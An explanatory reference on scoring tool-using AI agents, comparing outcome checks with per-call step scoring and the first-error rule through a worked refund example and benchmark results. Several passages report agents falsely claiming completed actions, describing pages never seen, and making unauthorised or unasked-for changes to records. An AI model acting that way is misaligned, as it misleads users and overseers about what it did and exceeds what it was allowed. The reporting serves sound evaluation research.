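# Scoring tool-using AI agents step by step, with no credit after the first error

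## What a tool-using agent does and what a grader can check

A tool-using agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using other software. A language model on its own only produces text, so developers give it *tools*, which are functions it can call by name, such as a database query or a payment request. Businesses use these agents in customer service, programming and office work. A grader can check the end result or check each tool use in turn. An agent that makes one early mistake and does everything else correctly may score very differently under the two methods.

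### Tools, calls and replies

The model receives a short written definition of each tool. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Define tools*, the definition has a name, a plain-text description and an input *schema*, a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters and the kind of value each one takes. In the page's example, the schema for a tool called `get_weather` has a required `location`, which is text, and an optional `unit`, which must be "celsius" or "fahrenheit". A *call* is one use of a tool. It consists of the tool's name and *arguments*, the values the agent fills in for the parameters.

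In the loop that Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes, the model never runs a function itself. It emits a structured request and stops. Outside code reads the name and arguments, runs the function and sends back the output (the *tool reply*). The model reads the reply and either makes another call or writes its final answer. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, a survey by Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), treats an early prompting method called ReAct as the standard form of this loop. In ReAct, the model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the observation that comes back, and writes another thought.

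Later calls often need information from earlier replies. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a common standard for connecting models to tools, illustrates this with a shopping basket. One call creates the basket and returns an identifier, `bsk_a1b2c3`. The model must then include that identifier in the next call, which adds an item. If the model passes another basket's identifier instead, and no access check stops the call, the item goes into the wrong basket even though the tool worked as designed.

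Other mistakes do produce a tool reply with an error flag and a message, for instance that the required location is missing. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* states that its Claude models will retry an invalid request two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. Model Context Protocol's *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal since adopted into the common standard, aims to let models see such messages. It discusses a flight-booking tool that rejects departure dates in the past. The schema can specify the date's format but not that the date must be in the future, so code inside the tool has to check that. Neither check will catch a correctly formatted future date that is a day later than the one the customer asked for.

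### Runs and states

A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, including every tool call and reply. Researchers also call this a "trajectory" or "rollout", and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for the attempt and "transcript" for the record. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can differ because the model's output varies.

The *state* is what the tools' records and the environment contain at a given moment. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a widely used test around a simulated shop and a simulated airline, and there the state is simply the contents of a database. Neither the agent nor the simulated customer can see the database directly. The agent can read it or change it only through calls, and each call *a* takes the current state *s* to a new state *s′* and produces a reply *o*:

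(*s*, *a*) → (*s′*, *o*)

A call that only reads leaves the state unchanged, so *s′* is the same as *s*. The shop in τ-bench has seven tools that write to the database and eight that do not, so an agent can make many misguided look-ups and still leave the records correct. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), also gives tools to the simulated customer of a telephone company. She can, for example, switch off airplane mode on her own phone, which changes the state without any call from the agent.

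### A refund in five calls

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's support desk and asks for a refund on her latest order. She gives her name and mentions the town she lives in. The *reference path*, meaning the sequence of calls that the test's authors fixed as correct, is as follows:

1. `find_customer(name)` returns the customer's id and the email address on file.
2. `list_orders(customer_id)` returns her orders.
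3. `check_policy(order_id)` returns whether the order qualifies for a refund, and for how much.
4. `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` pays the money back and returns a refund id.
5. `send_receipt(refund_id, email)` sends a receipt and logs the address it went to.

Calls 1 to 3 only read data, while calls 4 and 5 write it. In the three example runs of this task below, the agent ends by telling the customer, "Your refund has been issued."

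**Run A.** The first call returns two people with that name. The agent could have used the town to tell them apart, but it passes the wrong person's id to call 2. It then lists the stranger's orders, confirms that the latest one qualifies for a refund, refunds the correct amount and emails the stranger a receipt. No tool returns an error, and every argument from call 3 onwards is consistent with the earlier replies.

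This mistake is realistic. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks, including 45 in which the request matched more than one record and there was no way to tell from it which one the user meant. The models had instructions to ask a short question in such cases instead of guessing. They changed something without asking in 38.8% of the runs on those tasks, ranging from 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62% for DeepSeek V3.2. Run A is easier than those tasks because the customer has already supplied the missing detail.

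In **Run B**, the agent refunds the right customer the right amount for the right order. In call 5, it mistypes her email address. The mail tool accepts any validly formatted address, so this call runs too, but she never receives the receipt.

**Run C.** The agent picks the right customer but drops a digit when copying her id into call 2, so `list_orders` rejects the call. The agent reads the error message, repeats the call with the full id and completes the remaining steps correctly, making six calls in all. The rejected call changed nothing in the shop's records, so the run ends in the same state as the reference path.

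### Three things to look at

A grader may be a program, a person or a second language model. Any of these can examine the agent's closing message, the final state or the tool calls.

| Run | Closing message | Final state | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail: a stranger has the refund | Call 2 carries the wrong person's id, and calls 3 to 5 build on it |
| B | Pass | Fail: the receipt went to a wrong address | Calls 1 to 4 match the reference path, and call 5 has a wrong argument |
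| C | Pass | Pass | The tool rejects call 2 once, and the repaired call and the rest are right |

A grader that reads only "Your refund has been issued" has to pass all three runs, because the sentence is the same each time. In run B the sentence is true but leaves out the receipt. Anthropic makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight, but the grader should check whether the database contains a reservation.

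The agent's announcement and the database disagree much more often in some settings than in others. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined the 1,730 failures among 9,876 runs of τ²-bench by models from eight families. The agent's last message claimed a completed action in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, but in only 3% of the failed telephone-company runs. Advani sorted the messages by matching set phrases, and human readers agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200. The telephone figure may be low because customers can check their own phones, though Advani notes that establishing the cause would require more settings of that kind. Newer models still make such claims. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control a robot arm, GPT-6 Astra wrongly reported success in 15% of its failed attempts, and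 two systems using Claude Opus models did so in 27% and 34%.

An agent can also act on an unfounded claim. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that described a reservation page it had never captured, added both flights to the user's calendar and reported the booking as complete.

Reading the agent's closing message more carefully would not help much. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated refund desk. One fault was paying a refund without first checking that the order was eligible. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply to the customer unchanged, word for word. A language model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching faultless runs just as often because the replies contained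 no evidence of the faults.

A grader that checks the final state doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. Yao and colleagues compare the database at the end of a run with the database that the correct writes would have produced. In one of their tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much money she could save. The only change the agent may make to the database is one return, with a particular order number, item number and credit card, and its messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The database check and the message check each score 0 or 1, and the grade is their product, so failing either check fails the run. This comparison is fair only if a task has one acceptable end state, so the team watched more than 40 trial runs for each shop task and rewrote the customer instructions until it found no remaining ambiguity.

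On the refund task, this kind of check passes run C and fails runs A and B. It fails run B only because the shop logs where each receipt went and the target includes that log. If the check compared only refunds, run B would pass. A looser target could pass run A as well. For example, Anthropic sketches a state check for a support task that requires a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Read literally, that condition would pass run A, because it doesn't specify a customer or an order.

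A grader can miss extra changes in the same way. *Task Success Is Not Enough* checked specific goal conditions and, separately, whether the user had authorised each write. Of the runs that met their goal, 12.8% had also made an unauthorised change. Excluding the ambiguous tasks, which have no goal condition to fail, the figure was 4.1%.

Even a strict comparison of whole databases can miss a policy violation. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent might return the right item without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the shop's policy requires, and still end in the right state. The verdict is also a single yes or no. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which grades agents this way, acknowledges that the method overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction, and *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) adds that it does not show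 where a run went wrong. Runs A and B both fail, though one gave a stranger money and the other lost a receipt. Run C passes, and the verdict does not show the rejected call. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that in service workflows generally, a later repair can produce the desired final state and hide where the sequence first became invalid.

A grader has to read the calls to see any of this. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, list checks for whether the agent needed a tool, whether it chose the right one, and whether it found the right parameters and gave them the right values. Several tests now report such measures beside the final result. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) records whether the agent used the required tools in the required order and whether their inputs were valid. Barres and colleagues include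 a check that every call in the reference solution appears somewhere in the run. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) instead measures the share of expected actions that the agent carried out.

Comparing an agent's calls with a reference path is difficult because other paths may also be good. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight-booking problem as written after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Test designers can overlook a good path whether they specify the expected calls or the expected final state.

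In the rest of this reference, *outcome scoring* means grading only the final answer or the final state, which covers the first two columns of the table. *Step scoring* means grading each call on whether the agent chose the right tool, gave the right arguments and got the call to run. Outcome scoring can stop at pass or fail, but step scoring produces a verdict for each call and so needs a rule for combining them. The first-error rule, for instance, gives credit up to the first wrong step and none after it, so the score depends heavily on where that step falls. The choice of rule affects how much credit goes to run A, which went wrong at its second call and then handled the wrong customer's refund competently, to run B, which was right until its last call, and to run C, which made a mistake early and recovered.

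## Judging one call: the right tool, the right arguments, and whether it ran

Step scoring checks whether each call uses the right tool, has the right arguments and runs successfully. *T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) scores six parts of tool use separately, including planning, retrieving a tool and reviewing the result. *ToLeaP* (2025) reported that small open models scored about 99% on T-Eval's instruction-following test in JSON, a standard data format. *Planning, Creation, Usage* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) introduced UltraTool, a test that separately scores noticing that a step needs a tool, choosing the tool and supplying its arguments. GPT-4 had the highest overall score on UltraTool, at about 75%.

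### The checks as formulas

Suppose a run has *n* calls and the grader has paired each with a call in the reference path. For call *i*:

- *Sᵢ* is 1 if the agent chose the reference tool, and 0 otherwise.
- *Gᵢ* is 1 if the agent chose the reference tool and every argument is right, and 0 otherwise.
- *Eᵢ* is 1 if the tool ran the call and replied without an error, and 0 otherwise.

The three scores are then:

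tool-selection accuracy = Σ*Sᵢ* / *n*

argument accuracy = Σ*Gᵢ* / Σ*Sᵢ*

execution success = Σ*Eᵢ* / *n*

Argument accuracy defined this way covers only calls to the right tool. If an agent makes 20 calls, picks the right tool in 16 and gets all the arguments right in 12 of those, its tool-selection accuracy is 0.80 and its argument accuracy is 0.75. Their product, 0.60, is the share of calls with both right. A grader who divided by all 20 calls would report an argument accuracy of 0.60 for the same agent, so published figures are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

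Extra calls lower the score if *n* counts the calls the agent made, and omitted calls lower it if *n* counts the calls in the reference path. A grader can also give credit for each argument instead of each call. The five calls in the refund example have seven arguments in total, so Run B, with its mistyped email address, gets 4/5 by call and 6/7 by argument. *PluginEval* (2026) is stricter and passes a request only if the agent made every required call with every argument correct.

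Some scores that look like tool-selection accuracy only check whether the named tool exists. The function-name score in *RGFC* (2026) is 1 for any name on the list of registered tools, 0 for any other name, and −1 if the model gives no name. This catches invented tools, but an agent that called `issue_refund` when it should have called `check_policy` would still score 1.

### Whether the agent needed a tool

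All three checks assume that a call was appropriate. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) sorts cases by whether the model needed a tool and whether it called one. The errors are skipping a necessary call and making an unnecessary one. Whether a tool is necessary depends on the model, since one model may need a tool for a calculation that another can do unaided.

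A test in which every task requires a tool can't reveal an agent that calls tools all the time. *PluginEval* therefore includes some requests for which a particular tool would be wrong and others for which any tool would be wrong. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built 18 environments that mix tasks that need a tool with tasks that don't. Their method for discouraging unnecessary calls cut tool use by 38% and lowered accuracy by only 1.7%, which suggests that many of the calls had contributed very little. Recent models also still fail to make some calls they need. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 made both errors.

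### How graders match arguments

Tool names come from a fixed list, so they are easy to compare. Arguments are harder because there may be several correct ways to write the same value.

**Exact comparison** works well for identifiers such as a customer id. But it marks a date written as "5 December 2026" as wrong if the reference has "2026-12-05", even if the tool accepts both. Huang and colleagues allowed for such variation by scoring arguments with Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits that turn one text into another. However, this method gives high scores to small slips, even those with large consequences. "2026-12-06" differs from "2026-12-05" in one character out of ten, so a booking for the wrong day scores 0.9. The mistyped email address in run B would also score close to 1.

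The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used ranking of models, uses **structural comparison**. A program parses the call into a tree, with the tool's name at the top and the parameters and values below it, and compares this with the reference tree, so differences in spacing don't matter. *UniACE* (2026), which restates the leaderboard's rules as instructions for a model judge, fails any call with a parameter that the reference lacks. Under that rule, a `get_weather` call that sets the optional `unit` to "celsius" fails if the reference omits `unit`, even if the tool defaults to Celsius. *CONFETTI* (2025) keeps the tree but scores text values by how closely their meaning matches the reference.

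**Schema validation** doesn't require a reference path. The validator in *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) checks for missing fields, wrong types and values outside a permitted list before the call runs. *Gecko* (2026) calls these syntactic errors and separates them from semantic errors, where the call fits the schema but the content is wrong. A validator accepts every semantic error, and it can also reject a call whose meaning is clear. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes a desktop assistant that crashed on the coordinates `x=331 y=79` because they had no comma between them.

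**Using a judge** is the most flexible method. A person or a model reads the call alongside the request and can accept any sensible wording. The judge can also accept a plausible but wrong value, and a model judge may give a different verdict if run again.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, measured how often such methods go wrong. Three experts reviewed 496 runs from four benchmarks and disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts. These verdicts were on whole tasks, but the graders reached them with similar matching methods. For the Berkeley leaderboard, which compares parsed calls and the state of a simulator, 40 of 200 verdicts were wrong. Some runs had failed because of punctuation or irrelevant fields. For LiveMCPBench, which uses a model judge, 29 of 95 were wrong.

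In one τ²-bench task, the agent made all five expected calls and left the database in the right state, but it failed because its final message didn't contain "1628". The customer had asked for the cost of her other upcoming flights after two cancellations, and the agent correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708. The test's target of $1,628 was wrong because it included the flights she was cancelling, and changing how answers are matched to the target wouldn't fix that.

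Vaghasiya and colleagues propose checking facts with a program first and using a model judge only for matters such as the quality of communication. The judge can't overturn a failed factual check. This design agreed with experts in 401 of 420 cases and was too strict in the other 19. The tasks differed from those in the audit, so the two sets of figures aren't a controlled comparison.

### Why the tool comes before its arguments

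The meaning of an argument's value depends on the tool that receives it. Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026), in *Agent Seer*, give an example from Git, a system for tracking versions of files. Seven of its tools have a parameter called `ref`. In `log` it sets the commit to start from, in `diff` it sets what to compare against, and in `show` it sets the object to display. If an agent calls `diff` instead of `log`, it may supply the same `ref` value as the reference, but that value now sets what to compare against instead of where to start.

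Graders therefore tend to check the tool first. *From Text to Voice* (2026) puts each error into exactly one of four classes: a wrong decision about whether to call a tool, a wrong tool, missing or invalid parameters, and wrong values. For the model Qwen3-Omni, wrong values made up 39.5% of errors, wrong tools 15.5% and parameter problems 14.6%. This avoids double counting, but it doesn't record argument errors in calls to the wrong tool. It also misses some partial successes, such as when an agent finds the right order but calls `check_policy` with its id instead of issuing the refund.

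Karumuri and colleagues extend the idea to the arguments themselves. Their program, Agent Seer, generates test scenarios from tool descriptions, and a model judge scores the calls in those scenarios. The results therefore describe the quality of the generated tests and not the performance of agents taking them. The judge gives six marks for arguments, each from 0 to 10 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

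- completeness: the call has every required parameter
- name: the parameter names match the schema
- value: the values are correct
- type: each value is the right kind of data
- format: dates and similar values follow the expected pattern
- relevancy: there are no parameters from outside the schema

The argument score is the average of the six. The judge's instructions also contain a *cascade*, in which one serious error pulls down other marks:

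| Error | Marks that also go to zero or near it |
|---|---|
| Wrong parameter name (2 or below out of 10) | Value, type, format |
| Missing required parameter | Value, type, format |
| Wrong value (3 or below out of 10) | Type, format, relevancy |

Without the cascade, a call whose only fault is one wrong value would score 5/6, or 0.83, on its arguments. With the cascade, it gets credit only for completeness and name, and scores 2/6, or 0.33. Karumuri and colleagues then average the argument score with scores for tool selection, whether a tool was needed, and the order of calls if there was more than one. A single call that pays the wrong person but is otherwise correct could therefore score (1 + 1 + 0.33) / 3 = 0.78.

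The first two rules in the table make sense. If a parameter name doesn't exist, the value never reaches the parameter it was meant for, so there is little point in checking its type. The third rule is harder to justify. The mistyped email address in run B is still text, has a valid format and belongs to a parameter in the schema. Setting those marks to zero penalizes the error heavily, but the marks no longer describe the call accurately.

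The third rule seems to have had a limited effect. The judge took marks off for argument values in 240 of the 391 scored records, but for types in only 46. Either most value errors were too mild to set off the cascade, or the judge didn't apply it. Arguments were still the main weakness. Only 42% of records had perfect arguments, compared with 77% for tool selection.

### Calls that run but are wrong

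Some wrong calls produce an error message. A *silent error* is a wrong call that runs without one. *RITE* (2026) also uses the term for tool replies that fit the schema but are wrong, when no error appears.

The refund example shows how little the execution check says about silent errors. Here are the scores for the three runs, with arguments compared against the reference path:

| Run | Right tool | Right arguments | Ran | Final state |
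|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong customer | 5/5 | 1/5 | 5/5 | Fail |
| B: mistyped email | 5/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 | Fail |
| C: rejected call, then repair | 6/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | Pass |

Ranking the runs by execution success puts the best one last. Run C is the only run that served the customer properly, but no other run had a failed call. Run A gets full marks for execution because the id it used was valid, even though it belonged to someone else.

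The score of 1/5 for run A's arguments depends on what the grader compares them with. Karumuri and colleagues tell their judge not to penalise values that come from earlier tool replies. Under that instruction, calls 3 to 5 would pass. Even call 2 might pass, because the stranger's id appeared in the reply to call 1.

A call that runs has passed only the tool's own checks, which may be minimal. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* examined 335 failures in programs that operate graphical interfaces. In 82 of those failures, the tools had accepted, translated or executed an action without checking that it was valid and safe.

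An error doesn't prove that the call was wrong, either. One reference path in *TRAJECT-Bench* includes a request for hotel reviews, and the stored reply is an error indicating that there are none. An agent that reproduced this call exactly would match the reference and could get the same error. The error message is in the body of the reply, so a grader that checks only for a separate error flag might record the call as successful.

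### Should use of the reply be a fourth check?

In run A, the agent made its mistake between two calls, when it misread the first reply. The three checks detect this only indirectly, as a wrong argument in call 2. *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026), which trains models to use tools on medical images, has two separate error types for mistakes made after a call. One is failing to read or use the output properly, and the other is drawing a wrong conclusion after a correct call. Its other four error types concern the call itself.

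Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also judge how the agent uses the result. In *Sci-PRM*, they trained a model to score individual steps in scientific problem-solving, where an agent might search the literature or run chemistry software. They label whether the tool was appropriate, whether the arguments and constraints were correct, and whether the agent interpreted and used the result properly. They test execution first, without giving it a separate label, and fail a step if its code produces an error or runs for more than 300 seconds, or if a search finds nothing.

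Steps that pass this test go through a second one. From the step in question, a model continues to a final answer *K* separate times. The step counts as correct only if the share of correct answers reaches a threshold γ:

(number of correct final answers) / *K* ≥ γ

A model judge assesses the choice of tool, the arguments and the use of the result during these continuations. But the training data stores a single 0 or 1 for each step, so the label doesn't record which of the three went wrong. The preliminary test can also be unfair, since an empty search result is sometimes the right answer, such as when a customer has never ordered anything.

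Adding a fourth check, on how the agent uses each reply, risks counting one mistake twice. In run A, misreading the first reply and passing the wrong id are the same error. One solution is to judge the use of a reply by the next call's arguments, and to apply a separate check only to the final message. That check is still necessary because an agent could make every call correctly, including a $40 refund, and then tell the customer to expect $400.

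### TRAJECT-Bench: two of the checks at scale

*TRAJECT-Bench* scores tool selection and arguments separately across thousands of tasks. It uses 1,228 tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for software services, in ten areas such as travel, finance and music. That number excludes duplicates and tools that produced errors when run. Vague tool descriptions were rewritten. The paper reports 5,670 requests in total, but its breakdown adds up to 5,870.

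In the *parallel* tasks, the calls don't depend on each other. A language model wrote sets of three to more than ten calls, and each set has two versions of the user's request. In the simple version, the user states what is needed and the main values. In the hard version, the user only hints at them, for instance by asking for hotels with a "good record" instead of hotels sorted by review score.

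In the *sequential* tasks, later calls use earlier replies. The developers drew a graph with an arrow from one tool to another wherever the first tool's output could fill one of the second's parameters. They built chains from this graph by hand, and a language model filled in the details. One chain finds a song on SoundCloud, fetches its metadata and then retrieves its lyrics.

For the main results, each model wrote out its whole list of calls at once, with placeholders for values that would come from earlier replies. There are three scores for the calls:

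- **Exact match** is the share of tasks in which the model chose exactly the reference tools. It ignores arguments.
- **Inclusion** is the share of reference tools that the model chose.
- **Usage** measures whether the arguments match the reference.

A model judge also rates whether the calls would satisfy the request and whether the final answer is correct. There is no separate score for execution. The ten models tested are now at least a year old:

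| Model | Simple: exact match | Hard: exact match | Hard: inclusion | Hard: usage | Sequential: exact match | Sequential: usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7 | 0.676 | 0.135 | 0.554 | 0.603 | 0.583 | 0.584 |
| Claude-4 | 0.846 | 0.445 | 0.668 | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.775 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.714 | 0.216 | 0.538 | 0.666 | 0.613 | 0.714 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 0.851 | 0.442 | 0.652 | 0.785 | 0.807 | 0.809 |
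| GPT5-mini | 0.817 | 0.155 | 0.589 | 0.626 | 0.693 | 0.692 |
| o4-mini | 0.823 | 0.376 | 0.629 | 0.726 | 0.789 | 0.748 |
| gpt-oss:120b | 0.652 | 0.174 | 0.559 | 0.671 | 0.538 | 0.694 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.833 | 0.439 | 0.669 | 0.757 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Qwen3-235b | 0.844 | 0.440 | 0.667 | 0.796 | 0.824 | 0.772 |
| Kimi-k2 | 0.815 | 0.321 | 0.666 | 0.772 | 0.821 | 0.793 |

Indirect wording lowered scores the most. On hard requests, the models found between 54% and 67% of the tools they needed, but none found the complete set even half the time. When calls depended on each other, scores changed little for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-k2 but a lot for GPT5-mini. Scores also fell as tasks required more tools, most steeply between three and five. Letting a model make calls one at a time and read the replies helped slightly. Claude-4's exact match rose from 0.445 to 0.463 on hard requests and from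 0.819 to 0.827 on sequential ones.

On hard requests, every model's usage score is higher than its inclusion score. This would be impossible if a missing tool counted as zero for arguments, so usage probably covers only the tools the model chose. The two scores can also move in opposite directions. In one experiment, where a search program first narrowed the tools to 20 candidates, Claude-3.7's inclusion on hard requests fell from 0.554 to 0.410 while its usage rose to 0.692. The search program had found only 58.5% of the necessary tools, which means many of the selection errors came from the search and not the model.

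*TRAJECT-Bench* describes four common kinds of failure. One is confusing similar tools, such as choosing a tool that lists Airbnb amenities when the user asked about hotel amenities. In another, more debatable example of this kind, the user wanted "a quick read on recent air pollution", and the model chose the tool for current pollution data. The reference path uses the tool for historical data, but a person might reasonably have made the model's choice.

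Models also made redundant calls, for instance fetching every airport code in the world to answer a question about Zurich and Geneva. Sometimes they missed what the user implied. When a user asked for somewhere that "past guests have loved", the model searched for locations matching "Vancouver" instead of sorting hotels by their reviews.

The remaining kind of error is choosing a tool without regard to its parameters. A user wanted airports in France, and the model picked a tool that lists airports but has no country parameter, which the correct tool had. A grader that checks the tool first will record this as a selection error and not check the arguments, even though the tool was wrong because it lacked a parameter.

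## Giving no credit after the first error: the rule, its arithmetic and the case for it

The simplest way to combine the step verdicts is to average them. The first-error rule instead counts only the *correct prefix*, the unbroken series of correct steps from the start of a run. Steps after the first error earn nothing, even if they pass their own checks.

### The formula

Let *n* be the number of steps, and let *cⱼ* be 1 if step *j* is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then:

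first-error score = (1/*n*) Σₜ (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *cₜ*), with *t* running from 1 to *n*

The product for step *t* is 1 only if that step and all the steps before it are correct. A wrong step makes its own product and every later one 0, so the sum is the number of steps taken before any error. If an agent takes five steps and only the third is wrong, the products are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 2/5.

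Two other rules use the same verdicts:

plain average = Σ*cⱼ* / *n*

all-or-nothing score = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *cₙ*

The same run scores 4/5 by plain average and 0 by all-or-nothing. A first-error score always lies between the all-or-nothing score and the plain average, and can equal either. The plain average exceeds the first-error score by the share of steps that were correct but came after an error, which is 2/5 in this run.

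Results for a whole test also depend on how the grader combines runs. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, divides the number of correct calls across all tasks by the total number of calls, which gives longer tasks more weight. The first-error scores discussed below are averages over runs, so every run counts equally. If an agent gets both calls right in one task and four out of eight in another, pooling the calls gives 0.60, while averaging the two runs gives 0.75. A fair comparison of scoring rules has to combine runs the same way for each rule.

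### Where the credit stops

A "step" in the formula can be a whole call or a single check within a call. If it is a whole call, it must pass every check to count. If it is a single check, the grader checks in order whether each call used the right tool, had the right arguments and ran, and stops at the first failure. A call with the right tool but the wrong arguments then earns one mark out of three before credit ends.

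Some scoring methods give no credit after the first error within a call but start afresh at the next call. *Bridging Perception and Action* (2026), which concerns agents that analyse satellite data, checks the tool's name, then the parameter names if the tool is right, then the values if the parameter names are right. A failure affects the marks for that call only. Karumuri and colleagues also use a cascade that removes marks within a call, but they then take a plain average over the turns of the conversation, so a wrong customer id would lower the mark for one turn without cancelling the marks for later turns.

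*Earth-Agent* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to whole runs. Its test has 248 questions about satellite data and gives the agent 104 tools. Experts wrote a reference path for each question, averaging 5.4 steps. One score counts how many tools match the experts' path, starting from the first call and stopping at the first difference. Another also requires the arguments to match, so a single wrong argument ends credit for the rest of the run. *RS-Claw* (2026), also on satellite images, has a similar score for tools and arguments together, where matching "stops at the first mismatch". Neither score includes a separate check that the call ran.

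A grader can also end the test early. In *CirrusBench* (2026), which tests agents on cloud-service support, the evaluation of a long task can stop before the last subtask, and the progress score is the number of resolved subtasks divided by the total. If the first failed subtask ends the evaluation, this is a first-error score. *CirrusBench* also counts the subtasks an agent skips and treats them as a sign of efficiency, whereas a call-by-call comparison with a reference path would treat a skipped step as an error.

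### What to divide by

Feng and colleagues divide the length of the correct prefix by the length of the reference path. Dividing by the number of calls the agent made would inflate the scores of short runs. On a five-call task, an agent that made one correct call and then stopped would score 1/1 instead of 1/5. *RS-Claw*'s separate score for tool names has this weakness because it compares the agent's sequence with the reference only up to the length of the shorter one. Read literally, its definition would give the agent in this example full marks.

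Dividing by the reference length also creates a smaller problem, because extra calls don't lower the score. An agent that makes all five calls correctly and then five unnecessary ones still scores 5/5, even if one of the extra calls pays a second refund. *PADME* (Garg, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) divides by the length of whichever sequence is longer, which gives this agent 5/10 and still gives 1/5 to the agent that gave up.

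### Scoring the refund runs

The reference path for the refund has five calls. With three checks on each call, there are 15 marks available:

| Run | Plain average | First-error score | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong customer | 11/15 | 4/15 | Fail |
| B: mistyped email | 14/15 | 13/15 | Fail |
| C: rejected call, then repair | 13/15 or 15/15 | 4/15 | Pass |

All three agents make call 1 correctly. In run A, call 2 uses the right tool with the wrong person's id, so the credit stops at four marks. The agent then passes another seven checks, because it keeps choosing the right tools and every call runs. The plain average includes those seven marks, so run A scores 0.73 even though the agent paid the wrong person. In run B, the mistake comes so late that the rule removes only one mark, the one for the last call having run.

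Credit for run C stops at the same check as for run A, so it also scores 4/15, even though the run succeeds. Its plain average is 13/15 if the grader uses the rejected attempt at call 2, which had the wrong arguments and did not run, and 15/15 if the grader uses the repaired attempt.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) score arguments in *GeoAgentBench* on the last attempt at each step, reasoning that it determines the step's outcome. Their test has 53 map-making and spatial-analysis tasks, averaging 6.7 calls each. They also report a first-error score for tool names, which they describe as measuring how closely the agent follows a standard procedure. Run C scores 2/5 on that measure because its third call repeats `list_orders` where the reference path has `check_policy`.

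If the grader scores whole calls, the first-error scores are 1/5 for run A, 4/5 for run B and 1/5 for run C. Run A's plain average is also 1/5, so the rule doesn't lower its score. The large gap in the table comes entirely from marks for choosing the right tools and making calls that ran while handling the wrong customer.

### The weight of an early error

If the first wrong call is number *k* out of *n*, the correct prefix has *k* − 1 calls. The agent therefore forfeits this share of the credit:

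(*n* − *k* + 1) / *n*

Under the first-error rule, an agent loses all credit for a ten-call task if its first error is at call 1, but only a tenth if it is at call 10. The plain average deducts a tenth for each wrong call, wherever it falls. Under the first-error rule, later errors don't lower the score further, so an agent whose only error is at call 2 scores the same as one that gets every call from call 2 onward wrong.

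One gentler way to give early errors more weight is to discount later steps. *Bridging Perception and Action* multiplies the mark for step *t* by γ^(*t*−1), where γ is a discount factor, and divides the total by the sum of those weights. With ten steps and γ = 0.9, a complete failure at the first step would lower the score by 0.15, and one at the last step would lower it by 0.06.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MTU-Bench*, reduce the credit for correct steps that closely follow an error. Their steps are turns in a conversation. A correct turn *j* whose most recent wrong turn is *i* earns:

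1 − *e*^−(*j*−*i*)

This comes to 0.63 for the first turn after an error, 0.86 for the second and 0.95 for the third. The run with only its third step wrong would score 0.70 on this softened average, between the first-error score of 0.40 and the plain average of 0.80.

### The expected score

Suppose each call is correct with probability *p*, whatever happened before. The chance that the first *t* calls are all correct is *pᵗ*, which is also the expected value of the product for step *t*. The expected first-error score is the average of these chances:

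(*p* + *p*² + … + *pⁿ*) / *n* = *p*(1 − *pⁿ*) / (*n*(1 − *p*))

The expected plain average is *p*, and the expected all-or-nothing score is *pⁿ*. Some values are:

| Accuracy per call | Calls | Plain average | First-error score | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
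| 0.99 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

An agent with the same accuracy *p* at every call gets a much lower first-error score on longer tasks, because the expected number of correct calls before its first error can't exceed *p*/(1 − *p*), however long the task. When *p* is 0.9, that limit is nine calls. The rule also magnifies small improvements. On ten-call tasks, raising the accuracy of each call from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the first-error score from 0.59 to 0.76.

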